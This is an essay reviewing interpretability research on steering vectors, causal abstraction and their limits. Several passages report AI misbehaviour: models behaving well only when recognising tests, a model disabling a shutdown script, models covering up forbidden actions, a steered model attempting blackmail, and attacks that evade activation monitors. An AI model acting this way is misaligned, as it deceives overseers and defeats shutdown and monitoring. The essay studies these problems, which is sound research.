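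Some steered activations may have no level of honesty. Geiger and colleagues define their alignment for swaps only for values that the network produces on some input. A strongly steered activation may lie far outside that range, as in the experiments by Shih and colleagues. Under such an alignment, the claim "honesty is now high" would have no defined meaning for that activation, even if the model then told the truth.

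Another question is whether honesty can cause truthful answers if they are part of it. Mossé and colleagues face a similar question about hiring, because being turned down for jobs may be part of what it is to belong to a disadvantaged race. They reply that the decision in a given experiment hasn't happened yet, so it can't already be part of the applicant's race. Similarly, a researcher could define honesty by the activations at one moment and treat the next answer as an effect. The causal claim is then coherent, but it concerns the model's state during one run, which is narrower than the lasting disposition people usually mean by honesty.

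### Any network can match any algorithm

Consistency is a weak requirement if researchers may use any alignment they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any network can be made to match any algorithm for the task it performs by choosing a suitable alignment. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it. The theorem also assumes that there are only countably many inputs, that the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.

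If no two inputs produce the same activation, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activation and calculate what the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, the map can then set the network's activation to one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. In that case the match comes from the map and gives no information about how the network gets its own answers.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In their task, a model reads a sentence in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, then names the recipient. The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, itself a neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in untrained language models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task. Linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed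 alignment search, came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

Linear maps may miss concepts that a network encodes in a more complicated way, but a sufficiently flexible map can find any concept in any network, presumably even a perfect honesty variable in a network that has never processed text. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago for the idea that the mind is a computer program. If we may map physical states to program states however we like, ordinary objects also count as running programs.

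A common response is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the class of permitted maps part of the definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only relative to that class. They think the choice of class should depend on the purpose of the explanation, and that researchers should look at generalisation and prediction. They also point out that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. If a network makes one mistake, an algorithm that includes the mistake will match the network better than the correct algorithm does, but only the correct algorithm lets us say that the network misrepresented something. The same is true of an honesty variable. If a researcher kept adjusting the alignment until it fitted every answer, no answer could count as a surprising lie.

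Generalisation is a sensible test if it is demanding enough. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs. Yet they found that flexible maps were accurate on held-out swaps even in untrained models, so new sentences built in the same way were evidently too easy a test. For honesty, one could fit the map on factual questions and test it on sales conversations.

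Restricting the maps doesn't always leave a single alignment. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, and observes that a network and a simpler model can have more than one alignment between them. Most steering research is already restrictive because it uses a single direction, but even a single direction can mislead.

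### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the network's three hidden units are (x, 0, x). The first unit has no effect on the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third. A researcher wants the network to behave on input 1 as if the input were 5.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
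|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, with the third unit swapped | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, swapped along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both swaps work for any pair of inputs, but only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines a disconnected unit, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant unit, which could affect the output but is zero for every input. Swapping along this direction uses the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one. Since both alignments are perfectly consistent, a researcher can't use consistency to determine which pathway the network normally uses.

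Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2, using sentences about two people like the ones above. They searched for a direction that carries the position of the names. Swapping along the best direction in one component of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average, although earlier research had found that this component contributes little. Swapping the component's entire activation didn't reduce the preference at all. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. They had more success with the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Swapping along a direction there reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5 per cent after they removed the corresponding part.

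Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good direction can include some of that variation. They also consider the GPT-2 result weak because the swap in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a large shift from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same.

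Wu and colleagues also apply the test to the tiny network. They remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine fails the test. It passes if the remaining vector is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code, because the output is then 5. But the suspicious direction then passes too, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling leaves the same vector. In this network, the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling.

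A better criterion is whether the edit makes later layers do something they don't ordinarily do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless departures from ordinary activations from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. In the table, neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) occurs naturally. (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first unit, but (3, 2, 1) is pernicious because it switches on a unit that is otherwise always off.

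It was hard to tell how often this happens in real models because nobody knew which pathways were normal. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch them off to see which edits depended on them. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, between 81 and 100 per cent of the successful swaps found by distributed alignment search worked mostly through the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen excluded the genuine gender direction from the search, it still found successful swaps, mostly through planted pathways.

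The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on later neurons leaving their ordinary range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful edits on a grammar task did when the researchers kept the search away from the genuine direction. Distributed alignment search will therefore use a hidden pathway if one is available, as Makelov and colleagues feared. There is little sign so far, however, that ordinary models contain many such pathways detectable in single neurons.

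Liu and Chen tested ways to detect bad edits on the gender task. Two common measures of how far an edited activation is from ordinary ones did worse than chance in all four models, because edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to ordinary activations. They got better results by clamping each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the edit's effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.82 and 1 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

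Researchers could run the same check on a direction thought to represent honesty. After an edit along that direction stops a model from lying, they could clamp the later neurons to the ranges they have when the unedited model tells the truth. If the model lied again, the edit would have depended on activity that doesn't occur when the model is honest without it. If the model stayed truthful, the edit could still be working through an unusual combination of values that are each within the normal range.

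## The view that an edit only has to work

A company that wants its model to stop lying may not care whether an edit uses a normal pathway or a dormant one, as long as the lying stops. On this pragmatic view, people should judge a steering vector by whether it produces the behaviour they want with side effects they can accept. Whether it "really" sets honesty doesn't matter, because no decision depends on the answer. Medicine offers some support for this view. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. They know from experience that it helps and that the useful dose is close to a poisonous one, so they test patients' blood.

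### From explanations to tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now picks a goal for future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently when tested. It then looks for a proxy task, a measurable version of that goal on an existing model.

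Experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for this change. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few features from a list of many thousands, in the hope that people can interpret the features. For much of 2024, the team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild activations from few features. The error shrank, but it was unclear how useful that improvement was. The researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on a task. They had predicted that a probe built on these features would work better on unfamiliar texts, but this was mostly false.

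The team's main example of pragmatic work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The edit made the tests useful again, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

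This example supports pragmatism less than it seems to. The auditors wanted to know how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it didn't suspect a test, not to make it misbehave. The 8 per cent figure measures that only if the vector removed the suspicion without encouraging misbehaviour in some other way. A vector that made the model reckless could have produced the same figure. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty, and adds that the chosen vector led the model to attempt blackmail, while many others stopped it from mentioning tests without having that effect. When researchers use an edit to measure something, they have to check what it changed rather than judge it by whether it gives the result they want.

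*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The purpose of these investigations is practical, but their findings are claims about internal states. An investigator who concludes that a model knew its target was real is claiming more than that some edit would have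 stopped the attack.

One tool for this work turns activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked this with independent methods. Because written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing, Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

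Some researchers still expect a full explanation to be possible. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. Cammarata thinks early image models seemed tangled because of fixable design flaws and weak tools. With an improved design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in such a model's last layer were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, understanding a model may take less work than the pragmatists assume, though they could still answer that a vector can work even if no one understands the model.

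### Success and coherence

The view that an edit only has to work requires a way to measure how well it works. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures. The first, the intervention success rate, is how often turning up a feature has the intended effect on the text. If the feature is "references to Paris", the model should mention Paris more. But a model that answered every prompt with "Paris Paris Paris" would score perfectly on this measure, so the researchers also measure how much an edit reduces coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. A language model scores coherence, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human raters and a grammar checker.

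They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a sentence about what the writer hopes to accomplish in ten years. A question with one right answer would be an unfair test, because mentioning unicorns in the solution of an integral would spoil the solution.

The two scores have to be read together. For example, a vector might get Paris into 40 per cent of answers at a coherence of 9 out of 10, and into 80 per cent at a coherence of 5 when applied more strongly. If a written instruction gets it into 70 per cent at a coherence of 9, the vector's higher maximum doesn't help anyone who needs readable text.

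Bhalla and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three models with between 2 and 8 billion weights. Edits often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting, and their success varied between features and models. For simple, concrete topics, the best edits took a word's direction from the model's output vocabulary. Steering vectors and probes did worse, probably because they had picked up accidental features of their training texts. AxBench, an independent benchmark from 2025, gave similar results. The four models Bhalla and colleagues tested are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

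Whether steering works better than prompting also depends on the task. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering did slightly better than prompting at personality traits and much worse at imitating public figures. Google DeepMind therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so editing its activations could not have increased compliance further.

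There are fewer direct comparisons with fine-tuning. Google DeepMind reports that fine-tuning or better data is often sufficient. Steering was attractive for Sonnet 4.5 because it is very hard to write training scenarios that a model can't recognise as artificial. The two methods can also work together. In a project the team supervised, every training example contained a misleading cue that the researchers were not allowed to remove. To keep the model from learning to rely on unwanted concepts, they deleted the directions for those concepts from the activations during fine-tuning.

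All these comparisons depend on which side effects researchers thought to measure. A coherence score detects garbled text, but it would miss a steered model giving worse medical advice in fluent English.

### What the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues argue, in reply to the pragmatists, that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. They ask researchers to state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The last column of the table below applies these terms to an imagined honesty vector.

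| Term | Meaning | For an honesty vector |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly | The change in how often the model lies under pressure, over a stated set of prompts |
| Intervention class | The manipulations that the claim covers | Adding between 0 and 4 units of the vector at layer 20 |
| Equivalence class | The hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart | "It increases firmness", "it increases caution", and anything else that fits the results |

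An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. The change on the tested prompts is identifiable because the researchers measured it, and any remaining hypothesis must match that measurement. The change in sales conversations may not be identifiable, because a model that the edit made firmer would tell a buyer the truth about a faulty gearbox when asked, while one that it made more cautious might decline to answer.

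Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, more prompts of a kind already tested may never separate firmness from caution, but a few questions about gearboxes could.

They also use Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions by the evidence they need into three rungs, association, intervention and counterfactual. In their refusal example, a probe's success is evidence on the first rung, and the effect of replacing a layer's activations is evidence on the second. An effect on the tested prompts doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will stop new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. A counterfactual question is about a single case, for example, what change to the activations would have made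 the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked.

Averages don't show which prompts an edit changed. If an edit raises refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts, it may have added 20 refusals and removed none, or added 40 and removed 20. In a network, a researcher can find out by rerunning each prompt with the edit. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for fully specified edits. Their worry makes more sense for a question like "would the model have refused if it had been more honest?", because someone has to specify what else stays fixed.

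Steering is one of their case studies. Successfully steering a model with a vector provides evidence on the intervention rung of the causal ladder. Saying that "the model represents honesty" is a stronger claim, because it means that the model has an internal variable for honesty that plays a causal role. To support that claim, they would want the vector to work on other kinds of text, act within a limited subspace, and combine properly with other interventions. For example, adding an honesty vector and a formality vector together should produce both effects.

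They call for different levels of precision for different purposes. Steering may require only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, but editing a piece of stored knowledge requires the individual variable. A pragmatist could easily accept this, since the standard depends on the task.

### Where the handle will fail

The two sides disagree about how to find out where an edit will stop working. Joshi and colleagues list failures that occurred despite earlier good results. Probes became unreliable on new kinds of text, steering vectors were too strong or too weak on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's knowledge failed when someone rephrased the question. They think a theory of what the evidence identifies can show in advance which assumption to check. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them using that data alone.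 An honesty vector has the same problem if all the honest texts are also cautious.

Pragmatists respond that researchers should test more widely. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. It tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal, and what happens on a different distribution of texts. Researchers can do this without defining deception in terms of activations.

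Both sides cite the disappointing results of probes built on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind takes these results as evidence that a practical test can expose a mistaken hope. Joshi and colleagues say the failure was predictable because the training data never determined which features should carry over to new texts. Their explanation is plausible, but it came after the tests. Practitioners would have more reason to spend time on the theory if it regularly predicted which edits would fail.

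Wider testing only limits how often the model could be lying in the kinds of conversation tested. If 3,000 randomly chosen customer-service conversations contain no lies, one can be 95 per cent confident that the model lies in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. However many customer-service conversations the tester adds, the bound doesn't cover medical advice or negotiations. The tester has to choose which kinds of conversation to try next, and a hypothesis about what the vector changes is a good guide. The pragmatists can use such hypotheses too, and Google DeepMind explicitly counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task.

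Testing is weakest when the model can recognise a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. More tests of the same sort would have confirmed the 0 per cent result. Testing is also weak for models that don't exist yet, which Google DeepMind ultimately cares about most. In both cases, people have to infer how a model will behave in conditions they can't test. An edit's past success supports that inference only if they have some reason to think the same mechanism will operate in those conditions.

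### One behaviour, many internal patterns

That reason may be hard to find, because a network can produce the same behaviour in many ways. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Their usual example is pain, which an octopus might feel although its nervous system is very different from ours.

In 2024, Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that read a model's activations to catch harmful outputs. They searched for text, or for small changes to the model's numerical input, that would make the model produce harmful content while its activations looked harmless. These attacks produced harmful content more than 90 per cent of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. The researchers retrained a monitor on all the previous attacks more than 70 times, and each time they found a new attack that got past it. So harmful behaviour doesn't depend on a single direction in the activations,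 or even on a few.

Networks can also make up for missing parts. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B while it recalled facts. Removing some layers made little difference even though they contributed a lot to the answer, because other parts of the network typically made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If a layer contributes 10 units towards the right answer and the rest of the network makes up 7, removing it lowers the total by only 3, so the change in the total understates the layer's usual role. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair among its reasons for doubting that complete reverse-engineering is feasible.

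These results partly support the pragmatists. If many patterns lead to the same behaviour, and steering vectors are provably not unique either, there may be no single honesty direction, and it makes sense to accept any edit that works. But the existence of alternatives also makes each edit less dependable. Joshi and colleagues point out that when editing one set of components is sufficient to change a behaviour, editing other components may be sufficient too, so the first edit may not be necessary. An edit could therefore disable one mechanism that produces lies but leave another intact, and the tested prompts may never have triggered the second mechanism.

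It isn't clear how often this happens without an adversary. Bailey and colleagues searched deliberately for activations that would fool a monitor, and ordinary conversations involve no such search. But a company that kept training a model until a probe stopped detecting deceit might accidentally be running much the same search, and could end up with a model that deceives people in a way the probe can't detect.

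The attacks also support the pragmatists' claim that people can find failures without a theory of the concept. The attackers needed only a monitor to fool and a way to tell whether the output was harmful, not an account of what harmfulness is inside a network. Researchers could test a steered model in the same way by searching for prompts that make it lie despite the edit, which should expose weaknesses faster than random sampling. If the search found nothing, they still wouldn't know whether no such prompt existed or the search had missed one.

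## Whether a steering vector changes one concept and nothing else

The views described so far disagree partly about facts. If many different vectors make a model behave the same way, its behaviour can't show that one of them is the direction for honesty. And if a vector raises caution along with honesty, the change in behaviour isn't evidence about honesty alone. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that having several equally good vectors matters less than one might expect, and that side effects are the more serious problem.

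### Many vectors with one effect

Suppose a layer passes on three numbers and every later layer reads only the first. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the activation (2, 1, 4) gives (3, 1, 4), and adding (1, 5, 0) gives (3, 6, 4). The later layers read 3 in both cases, so the model's output is the same, although the two added vectors are almost 80 degrees apart. Adding any other vector whose first number is 1 also gives the same output. If one of these vectors makes the text more formal, they all do, so no experiment on the text can identify one of them as the formality direction.

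In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that real models are in this position. A small push v changes the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token, by roughly Jv. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ or any multiple of it to v doesn't change the effect. The vectors that J sends to zero make up its null space. In the example, these are all the vectors whose first number is 0.

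The argument assumes that the network is smooth enough for the approximation to hold, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and that at least some changes to the activations affect the output. These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that the null space contains a nonzero vector. A model has many more possible next tokens than numbers in an activation, so every nonzero vector could change the output at least slightly. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are interchangeable on every prompt only if the difference between them is always in J's null space.

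Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large because activations vary in few dimensions. Across 200 prompts, activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 200 dimensions. Later layers might also respond to a direction in which activations hardly ever vary, as they do in a dormant pathway. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as the directions later layers ignore. Exactly equivalent vectors may therefore be rare in real models, though nearly equivalent ones could be common.

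### Testing the equivalence

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also tested the idea on generated text. For formality, politeness and humour, the researchers computed a vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and added to it a random vector at right angles to v. They compared what the models wrote for 100 new prompts with and without this addition, scoring each text by words and stylistic features typical of each trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed by a negligible average of 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. According to the paper's conference abstract, orthogonal perturbations achieved 95 to 100 per cent of the original effect.

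This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The random vectors scored 95.6 to 101.5 per cent as high as v even when the researchers added them without v. Under the theory, a vector that later layers ignore should do nothing by itself. If a random vector scores as high as the formality vector, the most likely explanation is that the score barely responds to steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values above 100 per cent to scores already near their maximum, which would also prevent the score from showing differences between vectors.

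A later version of the paper drops the figure and compares the logits directly. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. In Llama the distances were 119.1 and 64.4. So two vectors with similar scores for a trait can have quite different effects on the rest of the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that the orthogonal addition changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v with a random vector of the same length moves the steering vector about 1.41 times as far as adding an orthogonal vector does. So we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the orthogonal addition affected the logits as much as any other change of the same size, and Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

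If two vectors had the same effect on every output, the choice between them wouldn't matter, just as it doesn't matter in Hernán's example whether someone runs clockwise or anticlockwise round the park. The only problem would be that nobody could say the model represents formality along v rather than along v + v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath draw much the same conclusion, that steering works but its success doesn't show what a direction represents. Vectors that match on one score but differ on others are a bigger problem, like the two diets that lowered total cholesterol equally but had opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

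The conference abstract lists four kinds of extra structure that could make a vector unique: statistical independence, sparsity, validation across different sets of prompts, and consistency across layers. In the three-number example, choosing the sparsest vector, the one with the fewest non-zero entries, would give (1, 0, 0). Testing on prompts where a later layer also used the second number would distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 5, 0). But each requirement adds an assumption. For instance, if we rotated the axes used to describe the activations, a different vector might be the sparsest. Venkatesh and Kurapath haven't tested whether constraints such as independence or sparsity single out one vector in practice.

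Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on new topics and genres. Most differences between v and the perturbed vector were small to moderate, but those for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, even on the familiar kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. Still, truthfulness is the closest of their traits to honesty, and the evidence that vectors are interchangeable is weakest for that trait.

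### Truthfulness edits at random locations

An edit can also succeed at many places in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined inference-time intervention. This method uses probes to find the attention heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a steering vector at those heads. It selects 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B. Wang and Veitch tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. Steering at the selected heads gave a much better combination of truthfulness and informativeness than steering at 16 random heads. This seems to show that the model encodes truthfulness in the selected heads.

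However, the method computes its vectors from the same activations as its probes, so heads where the probes do badly may get poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using a fine-tuning procedure that raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones but restricting it to adding a vector at the chosen heads. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning without the restriction. At random heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found that editing any one of 5 was enough, although the probes had not been very accurate at any of the 5.

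The single-head edits were less local than they sound, because Wang and Veitch added the vector at one head but set its strength using the outputs of every head in the same layer. An edit at one head could therefore use information from the other heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only rates supplied answers. These heads may matter to the knowledge stored in the model even if they aren't special for controlling the text it generates, though Wang and Veitch don't consider this established.

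Their result is still strong evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already argued that such an edit doesn't show that the location is necessary or the best one to edit. If five heads out of 24 can each make a model truthful, a researcher who finds one of them learns little about how the model normally produces true answers.

### Fat-handed interventions

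Suppose someone tests whether heat keeps people awake by opening a bedroom window to cool the room. If the open window also lets in traffic noise, a change in how well people sleep could be due to the temperature or the noise. This makes opening the window a fat-handed intervention, but only for some outcomes. It would still be a good way to find out how temperature affects a potted plant, as long as the plant doesn't respond to noise or anything else that comes in.

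An intervention can change more than its target without being fat-handed, because the other changes may be effects of the target. If a sleeper pulls up the blanket because the room is cooler, that is an effect of the temperature. Similarly, a more honest model might admit ignorance more often and so sound less confident, which would be an effect of honesty, or perhaps part of it. But if the honest texts used to make the steering vector were also cautious, the vector might increase caution directly. Finding that the model sounds less confident doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

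*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the patterns of neurons that represent different concepts can overlap. If two patterns share neurons, an edit to one may change the other. This is a general reason to expect edits to neural networks to be fat-handed, meaning that they affect more than the target concept.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Selectivity is easier to test with artificial sentences, because researchers can decide which concepts are independent. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate sentences such as "The expert announces the parameters in recent days." Each sentence had a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations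 of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, for up to about 383,000 of these sentences. They also controlled how strongly pairs of concepts were correlated in the training data.

The features were well separated by the usual measures. Most responded to only one concept, although it took at least ten features to capture a concept well. Probes for one concept did no better than chance at detecting the others. One would therefore expect increasing "positive sentiment" to leave the tense unchanged.

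To test whether steering changes only the target concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature with the most influence on each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes at the last layer to measure how much every concept changed. The target concept changed as intended, but many unrelated concepts changed too. The researchers define selectivity as the size of the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in the values of other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of their twelve settings.

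At a selectivity of 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. If the target is positive sentiment, the other concepts have eight values between them, so each value changes half as much as the target on average. This sum somewhat overstates the side effects, because a shift towards the active voice is also counted as a shift away from the passive. A few features were much more selective, scoring as high as 2.74, so some concepts could be controlled with fairly small side effects.

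The side effects were predictable. When the researchers steered with two features at once, the sum of the features' separate effects accounted for 93 to 100 per cent of the variation in the result. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features act on separate subspaces but can still affect the same concepts later in the model, so features that are separate at the edited layer may not have separate effects.

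If the effects of features add, one feature could cancel another's side effect. Suppose feature A raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 3 and lowers those of the present tense by 1, while feature B raises them by 0.5 and 2. If adding B at half strength halves its effects, then adding it at that strength along with A raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 3.25 and leaves those of the present tense unchanged. This works only for side effects that someone has measured.

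The sentences were much simpler than ordinary text, and the researchers measured changes with probes instead of reading what the models wrote. Setting a feature to five times its maximum is also a large change, and smaller edits might affect fewer other concepts. But the grammar can combine any tense with any sentiment, so nobody can defend the features by arguing that a change of tense was part of becoming more positive.

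### Better scores for the wrong reason

In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared the effects of steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed the stereotyped behaviour in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. Raedler and colleagues warn that aggregate scores hide this difference.

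For example, suppose that out of 100 answers, a model gives 40 that fit a stereotype, 40 that contradict it and 20 that are irrelevant. After steering, it still gives 40 stereotyped answers, but the other 60 all contradict the stereotype. The stereotyped share of the relevant answers has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A company that looked only at this percentage would conclude that the model had become less inclined to stereotype, even though it gives as many stereotyped answers as before.

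Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated behaviours would then be more likely to share a direction, and an edit would be less precise. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but the finding is still a reason to be careful about applying results from pretrained models to the fine-tuned models most people use.

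Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish efficacy, whether an edit changes the intended property, from specificity, whether it changes only that property. By their definition, a specific edit preserves general abilities such as fluency, preserves properties closely related to the target, and is robust. They found that an edit can look reliable on the standard checks yet compromise the model's safety in ways that only robustness tests reveal. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark that measures both the behaviour a vector targets and other behaviours that may shift, found that entanglement varies by model, so finding no side effects in one model is weak evidence that there will be none in another.

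Averages can also hide failures on the target concept itself. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely from sample to sample and was often the opposite of what was intended.

### Activations that no text produces

Adding a steering vector can give activations the same average as those of the target texts, yet put every one of them somewhere unusual. Suppose two casual texts have activations (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two formal ones have (3, 0) and (5, 2). The averages are (0, 1) and (4, 1), so the steering vector is (4, 0). Adding it to the casual texts' activations gives (4, 0) and (4, 2). These have the same average as the formal texts' activations, but neither matches the activation of either formal text.

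*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions commonly produce activations that differ from natural ones. The researchers tested vectors computed from average differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. For each method, they measured how far the edited activations, taken together, would have to move to match a set of natural ones. This distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even though such edits typically change behaviour very accurately.

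Whether an unusual activation matters depends on what the researcher is claiming. Suppose a later layer subtracts an activation's second number from its first. The activation (3, 1) gives 2. Adding (1, 1) changes the activation to (4, 2), which also gives 2, so the edit is harmless for a claim about the layer's output. But the first number now contributes 4 instead of 3, and the second takes away 2 instead of 1, so a researcher studying those contributions separately would get the wrong figures.

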